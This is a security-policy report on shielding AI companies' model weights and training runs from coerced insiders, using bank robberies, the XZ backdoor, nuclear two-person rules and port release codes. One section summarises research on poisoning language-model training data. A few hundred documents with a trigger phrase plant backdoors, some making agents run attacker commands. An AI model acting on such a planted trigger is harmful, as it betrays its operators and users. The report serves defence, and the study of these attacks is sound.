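The pressure on the maintainer was unkind and apparently calculated, but it wasn't coercion, because nobody threatened his safety, family, freedom or money. The worst he faced for refusing was more complaints from strangers, and he could have ignored them or given up the project. He is better described as deceived, since he would have refused if he had known what Jia Tan was planning. A campaign to disgrace him publicly unless he handed over control would have been coercion, because it would have threatened his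 reputation.

The case is still a useful warning for AI companies about tired reviewers. An engineer acting under threat can tell a colleague that a change is urgent and that everyone is waiting for it, and the colleague may approve it just to end the nagging. A coercer also doesn't need to spend two years building trust if they can threaten someone the company already trusts.

### How much poisoned data it takes

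Attackers can also give a model a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding examples of the behaviour they want to its training data. Researchers used to assume that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which could be an impractical amount of text for a very large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

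A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and users would notice it quickly. In smaller experiments, the researchers also taught models to switch from English to German. They then taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, by poisoning fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples that turns a model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

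However, the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive realistic fine-tuning. In their language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as secretly sending out data.

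*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. When a request contained the trigger, which was ordinary-looking text, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 93 percent of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was about 10 percent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

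That experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as in the earlier study's 250 documents. The attack still occasionally worked with 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's amount. But Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so their study doesn't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents remains enough as the training data grows.

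Hu and colleagues found larger models easier to poison, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. The smallest models kept about 40 percent of it, and those with around a billion weights kept less than 15 percent. The models in that study learned a general preference for one thing over another, with no secret trigger. Fine-tuning may weaken a preference that shows up all the time but leave a triggered behaviour intact, because the trigger never comes up during fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with other data can strengthen its effect, at least in small models, so a company can't assume that the rest of its data will cancel out a small amount of poisoned data.

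An insider may have an easier task than the attackers in the experiments on initial training. Hu and colleagues assume an outsider who can only add text to the training data and knows nothing else about how the company trains its models. A coerced employee may know how the company filters its data and what later training includes. Sabotage by an insider is therefore plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that it works on a frontier model.

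### How sabotage differs from theft

The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, or roughly two megabytes of text. An egress limit does not stop them because they enter the company's systems rather than leave them. Sabotage of the kind alleged at ByteDance might require changing only a few lines of code.

A company has a better chance of undoing sabotage than theft. It can restart a damaged run from an earlier checkpoint. It can also withdraw a model with hidden behaviour if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but not if it has published the weights. The company still loses time and computing power, and it can't undo whatever the model did before anyone noticed.

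To pick a safe checkpoint, the company also has to know when the sabotage began. In the ByteDance case, a checkpoint from May 2024 would predate the sabotage according to ByteDance's dates but not according to the colleagues'. Keeping checkpoints for longer helps, but each one is another copy for a thief to steal. The company should store them where the people running the training can't delete them, and guard them as carefully as the finished model.

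An employee who confesses to sabotage can tell the company exactly what to remove, and the coercer may then lose almost everything, whereas confessing to theft can't bring back stolen weights. The coercer therefore has to keep the employee frightened for as long as the model is in service if a backdoor is to stay useful. A gang holding a hostage overnight could force someone to destroy a training run, but lasting pressure, such as blackmail or a threat to relatives abroad, would suit hidden behaviour much better.

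### Integrity controls when someone is under threat

In independent code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it takes effect. A threatened author therefore has to disguise sabotage as ordinary work, which is harder than doing it openly. But reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes and may miss a small, deliberate flaw. Threatening only the reviewer achieves little unless someone else submits the harmful change. If the company picks reviewers at random after the author submits the work, the coercer won't know in advance which reviewer to threaten.

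Code review misses changes made outside the code that reviewers see. Someone who read only the public source code of XZ would have missed part of its backdoor, which was only in the published package. The ByteDance colleagues similarly describe changes to software already installed on the training machines. A company can reduce this risk by having each machine check, before it runs anything, that the software is identical to the version reviewers approved.

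Digital signatures show which account approved a change and whether anyone has altered it since. But Jia Tan was authorized to sign new versions of XZ, and a coerced engineer's signature would be just as valid. Signatures are more useful after sabotage is discovered, because an investigator can use them to list everything that one employee changed.

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from, who added it and whether anyone has changed it. Checking this record should reveal when an employee has secretly replaced an approved file, but it won't expose one who adds a few hundred plausible documents through the normal process, and a threatened reviewer could approve them. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned training data written as ordinary prose usually worked better than staged conversations, which are easier to filter out. If the company comes to suspect someone,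 it can still use the records to find and remove what that person added without discarding the rest.

A training run is reproducible if a second team can repeat it from the recorded code, data and settings and get the same result. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost too much, but a team could repeat short stretches between checkpoints on separate machines. This would help expose tampering that isn't in the records, such as altered software on one machine, even if the engineer responsible kept quiet. Small numerical differences between machines can make the comparison harder, and sabotage that occurs at random may not appear in the stretch the team chooses. An exact repeat also wouldn't reveal poison in the approved data, because it would train on the same data.

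A company can automate many of these checks so that they rely less on employees who could be coerced. But an administrator who can switch off the automated checks is as vulnerable to coercion as any other employee, and should need a colleague's approval to do it.

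## Shared authority, delay and removing secrets from staff

Requiring a colleague's approval is a simple form of threshold control, in which an action requires any k of n named people to act together. The Northern Bank's vault was 2-of-2, because opening it needed both of the keyholders on shift. Multichain's signing system was 1-of-1 in practice, because one man's account controlled all its servers.

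When using an asset requires approval from k of n people, a thief has to coerce k of them. Any n − k + 1 of them can stop the company from using the asset by refusing, because only k − 1 people are left to approve it. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, three people can block an action by refusing, because the other two can't approve it on their own.

The percentages below are hypothetical. The theft column is based on attackers choosing exactly k people and having a 60 percent chance of coercing each one without an alarm. If the attempts are independent, the chance of coercing all k is 0.6^k, or 36 percent for two people and 21.6 percent for three. The lockout column is based on each person having a 5 percent chance of being out of reach when the company needs them.

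| Arrangement | People needed for theft | People needed to block | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 36% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 36% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 13% | 2.3% |

Going from one keyholder to two makes theft harder but nearly doubles the chance of a lockout. Adding a third person as a spare almost removes that risk. The 4-of-5 arrangement is the hardest to steal from, but any two of its members can lock the company out, whether because they are ill, under arrest or acting on a coercer's orders.

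A company can avoid some of this by setting different thresholds for different actions. It might require four people to approve releasing a copy of the weights but let any one of them stop a transfer. Stopping a legitimate transfer wastes a few hours of work, which is a small loss compared with a stolen model.

The theft column also assumes that one failed threat ends the attack, which is reasonable if the person who refuses raises the alarm. If they tell nobody, the gang can threaten the next keyholder, and sharing a key among more people can then make theft easier. A gang that can approach all three people in a 2-of-3 arrangement needs only two of them to give in, and the chance of that is 64.8 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single keyholder. The chance is 68 percent for 3-of-5 and 34 percent for 4-of-5.

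### When the approvers aren't independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if coercing one person doesn't affect the chance of coercing another. In Belfast the same gang seized both keyholders on the same night and held hostages from both households. Each man could see that the other was cooperating, and might have expected the hostages to suffer if he refused. If each keyholder alone has a 60 percent chance of being coerced, but the second's chance rises to 95 percent once the first has given in, the chance of coercing both is 57 percent, so the second keyholder adds almost no protection.

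Independence can fail even when the victims never meet, because some attackers are much better at coercion than others. Suppose half of all gangs can coerce 90 percent of the people they threaten, and the other half only 30 percent. The average is still 60 percent, but the chance of coercing two people rises from 36 percent to 45, and the chance of coercing three rises from 22 percent to 38. The capable gangs would carry out about 96 percent of the successful three-person thefts. Extra approvers mostly stop the weaker attackers, so a company that is mainly worried about a foreign intelligence service gains less from a third approver than the first table suggests.

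Approvers are harder to coerce together if they are in different cities, or if the company picks them at random after each request is made. If a gang has already coerced two people in a pool of 20, the chance that the company draws those two as approvers is 1 in 190. The gang could force the person making the request to resubmit it until those two are drawn, so the system needs to flag withdrawn or repeated requests.

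The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorised people to be present, each of whom must know enough about the task to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. A second launch centre normally has to send its own command too. A gang would therefore have to control two crews in different places.

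The requirement that both people understand the task is easy to overlook. An approver at an AI company who can't tell a full copy of the weights from a routine backup doesn't provide an effective second check. The nuclear rule also has a large exception, since the president can order a launch alone. If an AI company exempts its chief executive from its approval rules, the chief executive becomes the obvious person to threaten.

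### How much time a delay buys

The time needed to copy a model out of a company is the model's size divided by the speed of the connection. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

A gang could finish the transfer overnight on the faster connection. The next table shows how much of a two-terabyte model a gang could have transferred over the slower connection in the time captors held people in four of the cases already described.

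| Case | Time in captivity | Share copied at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tonbridge, 2006 | About 9 hours | 2% |
| Belfast, 2004 | About 24 hours | 5% |
| Paris, 2025 (the father) | Two days | 11% |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Four days | 22% |

None of these gangs held anyone long enough to steal the whole model. But storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model's size by three quarters and makes it somewhat less accurate. Stealing the compressed copy would take 4.6 days, only slightly longer than the Malaysian kidnapping lasted.

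A cap on transfer speed does little against a patient blackmailer. Removing two terabytes over a year takes an average speed of only half a megabit per second, and blackmail can last longer than that. The KGB controlled John Vassall for seven years. A monthly data quota for each person would do more to stop slow theft.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Who is right probably depends partly on what the system sends out. A cap of ten megabits per second allows roughly 300,000 tokens of text every second, so it might barely affect a computer that only answers written questions. Researchers who move checkpoints between data centres would need more than two weeks to transfer each two-terabyte checkpoint. A company could allow fast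 connections between its protected sites and only slow ones to the outside, but then every site on the fast network would need equally strong protection.

RAND's SL4 benchmark puts the limit in hardware, so an administrator under threat can't remove it by changing a setting. But someone with access to the building might still be able to replace the equipment or carry off the disks.

Delaying a transfer helps only if someone notices it and stops it in time. The two cryptocurrency owners who benefited from a 24-hour withdrawal delay were free to call the exchange before it ended. An employee whose family is being held may not be able to raise the alarm, so the alert has to go to someone else who can stop the transfer without that employee's permission. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a time-buffered review, which lets people check an action before it takes effect.

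Cryptocurrency vaults build this kind of check into withdrawals. The owner announces a withdrawal, which takes effect only after a set period, such as two days. Until then, anyone with a separate recovery key can cancel it and send the coins to a safe address chosen in advance. A thief gains little by stealing the recovery key, because it can't send the coins anywhere else. If a relative in another city holds the key, robbers in the owner's house can't finish the theft just by frightening the owner. But they can keep the owner captive until the wait is over, and the relative may hesitate to cancel if that could get the owner hurt.

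If a government detains an engineer for months, even an 18-day transfer will finish unless colleagues beyond the reach of its police revoke the engineer's access.

### Replacing release codes at two ports

Delays and extra approvers leave staff with something a coercer wants. Antwerp and Rotterdam, two of Europe's largest ports, tried to take it away.

Smugglers often hide cocaine in containers of legal cargo such as fruit, and then have to get it out of the port. Shipping lines used to email their customers a PIN code for each container. According to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024), companies often shared these codes widely, and in principle anyone with the code could collect the container.

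In 2018 the authorities in Rotterdam noticed a sharp rise in reports of containers that had disappeared or turned up in the wrong place. Traffickers were getting codes for the containers by hacking or from corrupt port employees, according to *Inside Job* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Van Herzeele (2025), who studies port security at Erasmus University Rotterdam, writes in *Narcotrafic et sécurité portuaire* that criminal groups also threaten port workers into helping them.

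A release code suited this kind of coercion well because it worked for whoever had it, and a frightened clerk could read it out over the phone in seconds. The clerk's company still had its own copy, so it might not realise anything was wrong until the container had gone.

Antwerp stopped using the pin codes first. *No more pin codes in Antwerp* (Büeler, 2024) says that from 15 January 2024 the port's terminals would release a container only after identifying the operator and checking with customs. The Port of Antwerp describes a check that uses the collector's port pass and a finger scan.

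Under Rotterdam's replacement, the Secure Chain, the shipping line digitally passes the right to collect a container to its customer, who passes it on to a named haulier, barge operator or railway company. All of them must be registered. At the terminal gate, the system compares the carrier on the driver's card with the carrier in the booking, according to the Port of Rotterdam's *All deepsea terminals Maasvlakte now verify operating carrier*. Rotterdam began with containers from Latin America on 31 March 2024 and finished with those from the Far East and Oceania in February 2025. By then the system had released more than 1.1 million containers, according to Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* (2025).

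A threatened clerk no longer has a code to give away. The clerk could still assign a container to the wrong carrier, but only to a registered company, and the system could record who made the change. Criminals can also target the drivers and their cards. In 2024, Dutch authorities confiscated ten port access cards that criminal groups were using in Rotterdam, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nearly $1B in Drugs Seized at Dutch Ports as Smuggling was Reduced* (2025).

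The clearest sign of an effect comes from Antwerp. Van Herzeele explains that stolen codes had helped traffickers use containers as "Trojan horses" to get people into the port, where they retrieved drugs from other containers. He reports how many of the people arrested for this work had come in that way. Subtracting them from the total shows what happened to the rest:

| How those arrested entered the port of Antwerp | 2023 | 2024 |
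|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a container | 58 | 13 |
| Some other way | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 127 | 111 |

Arrests of people who had hidden in containers fell by 78 percent in the year the codes disappeared. Arrests of people who got in some other way rose by 42 percent, offsetting almost two thirds of that fall. The new system probably closed one route, and many smugglers seem to have found another. Arrest figures depend on where the police look, so they can't show this for certain.

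Cocaine seizures fell too, but they are harder to interpret, because customs officers seize less both when less cocaine arrives and when smugglers hide it better. Antwerp's seizures fell from 121 tonnes in 2023 to 44 in 2024, then rose to about 55 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Amount of cocaine seized in Antwerp last year falls below record figures* (2026). Rotterdam's fell from 45.5 tonnes in 2023 to 25.9 in 2024.

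The wholesale price of cocaine in Belgium and the Netherlands fell to about €15,000 to €16,000 per kilogram in 2025, from the mid-€20,000s or more in earlier years, according to the *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) from GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime. The price should have risen if security at the ports had reduced the supply. More production in Colombia may have hidden some of the security's effect on the price, but there was clearly no shortage.

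Much of the cocaine trade moved elsewhere or changed its methods. GI-TOC reports that Dutch authorities seized eight shipments of more than a tonne in 2024, compared with 22 in 2021, while seizures of less than 100 kilograms increased. Smugglers also began using smaller ports and dropping packages into the sea for other boats to collect. *Cocaine seizures in focus*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), shows that seizures rose at many smaller European ports in 2024. Rotterdam's chief customs officer said that "the port is being avoided", according to The Brussels Times' *Cocaine seizures fall sharply in the Port of Rotterdam*.

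The codes can't explain all of this. The ports also increased their checks on containers from Latin America, and seizures in Germany fell by more than half in the same year. The decline in Rotterdam may already be over. Seizures there rose again in the first half of 2026, although Dutch Customs' *Customs seized more cocaine and less cannabis* (2026) warns that it is too early to call this a lasting change.

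The head of Rotterdam's seaport police says the new system has made the port substantially more secure, but Portbase, which runs the main platform behind it, gives no figures for fraudulent collections. The number of containers the wrong people collected before and after the change would be much better evidence than the weight of cocaine customs found. It would also help to know whether threats against clerks became less common, the benefit that matters most to them.

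Some staff may now be under more pressure. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2023–24 session that the integrity and resilience of port workers had become even more important as barriers to smuggling rose, because criminals need inside knowledge or help. At an AI company, attackers who find that researchers can't copy the weights may turn to the administrators who set researchers' permissions.

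Attackers may also turn to another company that has a similar model and weaker controls. Port cities have the same problem. In November 2026, Rotterdam, Antwerp and Hamburg called for equal security standards at every port, partly to stop crime from moving from one port to another, according to Dagblad010's *Rotterdam, Antwerpen en Hamburg werken samen tegen drugshandel* (2026).

### Letting staff use weights they can't copy

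RAND's restricted software lets people use a model without holding weights they could hand over, which is roughly what the ports did with release codes. Above SL3, RAND relies more on hardware and physical isolation, because a capable attacker may find a flaw in the software or force an administrator to change it.

At SL5, the company would keep weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection. Everyone with access would work under supervision, and the rules on moving data would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts out of the room. A gang holding an engineer's family hostage would have to send the engineer into that room, where a supervisor might notice something was wrong. The supervisor also needs to be hard for the gang to reach, because a gang that can coerce both people can defeat the check, as happened with the two keyholders in Belfast.

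RAND also proposes an irrecoverable key policy, under which nobody can retrieve a lost key or get in by an alternative route. This is less reckless than it looks, because Octo Tempest used help desks to get into its victims' systems. If no recovery process exists, a coercer has nothing to demand from the people who would have run it.

This protection creates a risk that the company will lose the model. In a 3-of-5 arrangement with no recovery, losing three of the five keys would make the encrypted weights permanently unusable. The company could keep a second copy under a different set of keyholders, but that would give thieves another target. The company could also limit the policy to one group of systems and accept that, in the worst case, it would have to train the model again.

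A more ambitious idea is to run the model on a device that can't output its weights. RAND recommends developing such devices, which would be similar to hardware security modules. They would take in a question and return only the model's answer. An employee could honestly tell a kidnapper that the device has no command for copying the weights.

Such a device would still leave several ways to attack the model. A coercer could force someone to ask it a very large number of questions and use the answers to train an imitation. RAND lists this method, called distillation, as an attack on model weights, and its SL3 benchmark limits how many times one login can run the model. The company must also put the weights into the device after training and may have to update the device's software later. Whoever controls those steps would become one of the company's key personnel. The device also wouldn't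 detect sabotage, so it would run a model that someone had already poisoned.

In 2024 RAND said that running production models at SL5 would need more research. But even without a full SL5 design, a company can already stop most staff from copying weights with software, require supervision in the rooms that hold the weights, and remove recovery routes it doesn't need.

### What these controls cost

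RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. How much an approval requirement slows work depends heavily on how often people need approval. If staff make 200 requests a week and two approvers each spend ten minutes on every request, the approvers spend about 67 hours a week in total, and researchers lose more time waiting. If the company requires approval only for full copies of the weights, and gives researchers software that makes such copies unnecessary, it may get only a few requests a month.

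People are also less likely to approve requests by habit when there are fewer of them. Suppose a gang has a 60 percent chance of coercing an engineer, and the engineer's colleague approves 90 percent of requests without really looking. The gang then has a 54 percent chance of success and doesn't need to threaten the colleague. In the earlier table, two independent approvers reduced that chance to 36 percent. A company can test for this by occasionally submitting requests that approvers should refuse and counting how many they approve. It should use the results to fix the process rather than punish people, or approvers will learn to refuse everything until someone senior overrules them.

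These rules are hardest to keep in an emergency, such as an outage that affects millions of customers when too few approvers can be reached. Most companies would want a way around the rules for such cases, but a coerced employee could exploit it by claiming or causing an emergency. RAND's SL5 benchmark says staff shouldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A company that finds this too strict could let one person shut systems down or restart them from approved copies in an emergency. It could still require several people to export the weights, since restoring service rarely involves sending a copy of the model outside the company.

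The controls can also put more people in danger. If theft needs two approvers, a determined gang may take two families hostage instead of one. If gangs do this, a two-person rule reduces the number of households affected only if it cuts attempts by more than half, and a three-person rule only if it cuts them by more than two thirds. Attempts could fall further than that, because each extra hostage-taking needs more people and gives the police another chance to hear about it. But nobody has measured the effect, and the company's risk may fall while its employees' risk rises.

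If a control only requires more employees to agree to copying the weights, a gang may take a second employee's family hostage. This is a good reason to prefer controls that prevent any number of employees from copying the weights. A gang may still take the first family if it doesn't know about these controls or doesn't believe in them, so the company should publish enough detail for outsiders to check them.

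## Vetting, reporting and protection of staff

Controls that would stop a theft don't stop someone from threatening staff, so a company also needs to know when that happens. Employers can try to avoid hiring people who are easy to pressure, watch for trouble after hiring, encourage staff to report threats, and protect staff and their families.

### Screening for leverage

US officials who decide on security clearances look for leverage that could be used against a person. They follow the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 subjects, including debts, drinking, sexual behaviour and foreign contacts. They have to weigh everything they know about the person together, including the potential for "pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress".

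The guidelines treat a hidden embarrassment as worse than an admitted one. Officials can count it against applicants if they conceal something that would damage their standing, but can give them credit for taking steps to make themselves less vulnerable. An applicant who has told their family about a gambling problem and is repaying the debts is in a better position than one who is hiding it. This is an improvement on the old bans that helped the KGB to blackmail John Vassall. But officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant with a secret can't be sure that it is safe to reveal it.

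Screening can't remove the strongest kind of leverage, because nearly everyone has someone they would break the rules to save. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) uses the Northern Bank robbery to show that even completely trustworthy employees can become a threat. It concludes that no background check or monitoring system can stop people from acting to protect their families.

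Screening also struggles to find people who are rare. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), on the security of laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins, gives the example of a lie-detector test for 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The test is fairly accurate, and the examiners can choose how suspicious to make it:

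| | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | About 40 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | About 5% |

At either setting, nearly everyone who fails is loyal. A company would do even worse at predicting which employees a criminal will threaten, because that depends mostly on the criminal.

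Screening results are hard to interpret. The US government rejected 192 of 31,349 applications to work with dangerous germs and toxins, or 0.6 percent. The National Research Council says this could mean that the checks were too weak, or that laboratories had already turned away unsuitable people. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won, which is a good reason for any employer to offer an appeal.

*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the NSABB, a US government advisory board on biosecurity, found very little evidence that many of the extra checks under discussion could identify dangerous insiders. These checks included psychological tests and credit histories, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. Confirming an applicant's identity and work history may still be useful, since it is cheap and could expose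 a planted candidate. But a company that believes it has screened out dangerous insiders may relax its other controls and end up less secure than before.

### Nationality and relatives abroad

Some governments threaten people abroad through relatives at home, so a company can reasonably ask where an applicant's close family lives. It is harder to decide whether the company should refuse sensitive work to everyone from a particular country, or to everyone with family there.

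The assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is probably the best argument for following security officials' advice about staff who may pose a risk. In June 1984 Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two Sikh guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for purely political reasons.

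The guards who assassinated Indira Gandhi did so willingly, and one was a long-standing favourite whom she trusted personally. Looking only at the assassination leaves out the Sikh guards who stayed loyal, and a general ban on Sikh guards would have treated them unfairly.

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of whom have close relatives in countries known for this kind of pressure. A government will eventually threaten two of the 200, and criminals will threaten two of the other 800. Refusing to employ the 200 would exclude half of the threatened employees, along with 198 people whom nobody would have threatened. A rule that no one can copy the weights without a second person would apply to all four threatened employees and let the company keep its staff.

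From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or positions, and several of those cases ended in acquittals or dropped charges. When the department ended the programme, it denied that prejudice had driven its decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

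In later surveys, many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said they were afraid to do research there or had thought about leaving. Such surveys measure fear better than departures, and the pandemic and better-paid jobs in China gave people other reasons to go. But the fear matters for security even if nobody leaves. Researchers are less likely to report that police have just visited their parents if they think the security office already suspects them. Screening by nationality could therefore discourage reports from the people the company most needs to hear from.

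The US clearance guidelines call for assessing each applicant individually. Officials may not discriminate by national origin, and a second citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Officials can still consider whether the foreign country involved is known to seek secrets from Americans, how close the applicant is to relatives there, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. In practice, these criteria put a heavier burden on immigrants, who are more likely to have close family abroad.

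Judges have ruled both ways in cases about foreign influence. In a case that the Department of Defense (2017) brought over influence involving Afghanistan, a judge granted the applicant access to sensitive information. In another case, administrative judge Foreman (2026) denied a clearance to an applicant who had applied in September 2023 and waited almost two and a half years for the decision. Few private employers or job candidates could wait that long.

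A company can keep individual assessment quick by limiting it to the few roles that need it. For example, everyone who can approve copying the weights, wherever they were born, would answer the same questions about their debts, their secrets and the people someone could threaten in order to coerce them. The company would then decide what help or restrictions each person needs, give its reasons in writing and allow an appeal. Assessors can still be prejudiced, but written reasons make prejudice easier to challenge.

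### Continuing checks

Someone with no debts, secrets or threatened relatives when they are hired may have all of them five years later. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program therefore keeps checking people who work with nuclear weapons for as long as they hold the job.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sorts posts by access and technical knowledge. People who could damage or launch a weapon, such as missile crews, hold "critical" posts. Crane operators who move weapons but lack technical knowledge of them hold "controlled" posts, and cooks are outside the programme. Critical posts require a Top Secret clearance and controlled posts a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

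A certifying official interviews each candidate and reviews their background investigation, personnel file and medical suitability. Candidates also take drug tests. After that, the official must observe them frequently, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Staff must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. The military can let someone start before their investigation is finished, but it never puts two such people on the same two-person team. An AI company could easily copy that rule for its approvers.

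Nobody has shown how much harm the programme prevents. According to a presentation to the NSABB, it is difficult to know what such measures have stopped. No theft by a coerced employee is known, which could be because of the checks, the two-person rule and armed guards, or a lack of attempts. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) describes how the department was revising the rules to train monitors properly, define the screening criteria more clearly and encourage reports by colleagues, which suggests that all three had been weak for years.

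The NSABB decided against a national version of the programme for biology laboratories. It thought the burden could drive talented young researchers into other fields, push the work abroad and isolate those who stayed, which might increase the danger from insiders. These were mostly predictions, but an AI company that competes for a small number of researchers has similar reasons to be careful.

Bunn and Sagan describe several people whom continuing checks missed:

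- Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests.
- Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years at a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.
- Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst and Russian spy, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.
- Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned them to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

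The clearest warnings came from Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. His superiors kept giving him good reviews because removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army needed psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was watching his messages.

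None of these five is known to have acted under threat, but their cases still show how little an employer can expect to learn about coercion, since a frightened employee usually gives fewer signs than Hasan did. Hanssen's searches also show the risk of keeping reports of threats where many of the security staff can look them up, since a coercer who controls one of those staff can then get the reports too.

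Bunn and Sagan cite a study of sabotage by IT staff in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried their supervisors or colleagues beforehand. The study looked only at people who went on to do harm, so it doesn't show how often such worries precede sabotage. If one employee in ten worries somebody in a given year, a company of 2,000 will have 200 such people and probably no saboteur. Managers can reasonably offer those 200 people help, but they can't treat them all as suspects.

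Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication for the top two of their five levels for protecting research secrets. They expect that companies might need government help with some measures at those levels, and advise companies that may want such measures to start planning now. Because the evidence for vetting is weak, a company should probably pay for shared approval and a good reporting line first.

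### Why victims stay silent

An employee who reports a threat early gives the company its best chance of stopping a theft, but may have reasons to keep quiet. If a gang has taken hostages, the employee may fear that a careless call to the police will get the hostages killed. Reporting blackmail means revealing the secret, often to a manager the employee will see every day.

Employees who are being coerced may also expect to lose their access if they report it, and a researcher who can't use the company's models may be unable to do their job. The danger is greater for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, because dismissal could send them back to the government that is threatening them.

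Anyone who has already done what the coercer wanted also has to worry about prosecution. In English and American law, duress is a defence to most crimes. It generally covers people who acted because someone threatened to kill or seriously injure them or someone close to them, if they could not safely escape the threat. US federal courts usually require the defendant to prove duress.

The Belfast keyholders fit this description well. Vassall would have had much more trouble, because threats to reveal a secret or ruin a career don't normally count, and a court would have asked why he didn't go to his ambassador in seven years. The defence therefore protects hostages' relatives much better than blackmail victims. It also weakens if the victim could safely have gone to the police and didn't, so a company should tell its staff that reporting early may protect them in court.

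A valid defence doesn't spare anyone an investigation either. The court acquitted the younger Belfast keyholder almost four years after the robbery.

### Reporting without automatic punishment

The case for leniency is that a company gains much more from learning about a threat than from punishing whatever made it possible, and that fear of punishment helps the blackmailer. The US clearance guidelines partly reflect this, as officials consider whether someone reported a problem voluntarily, told the truth and sought help, and credit people who promptly report threats from abroad.

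A company has good reason to suspend a threatened employee's access to model checkpoints, however honest the employee has been. The coercer may still be able to pressure them, and they may not have told the whole story, but these risks don't justify punishing them.

In the nuclear programme, a certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties for up to three months, and extend this to a year, without starting the process of removing them. Removal requires written reasons and a second official's review. An earlier version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), stated that losing certification was neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. Suspension may still feel like punishment to staff who lose interesting work, so a company should keep paying a suspended employee in full and promise a date for reviewing the decision.

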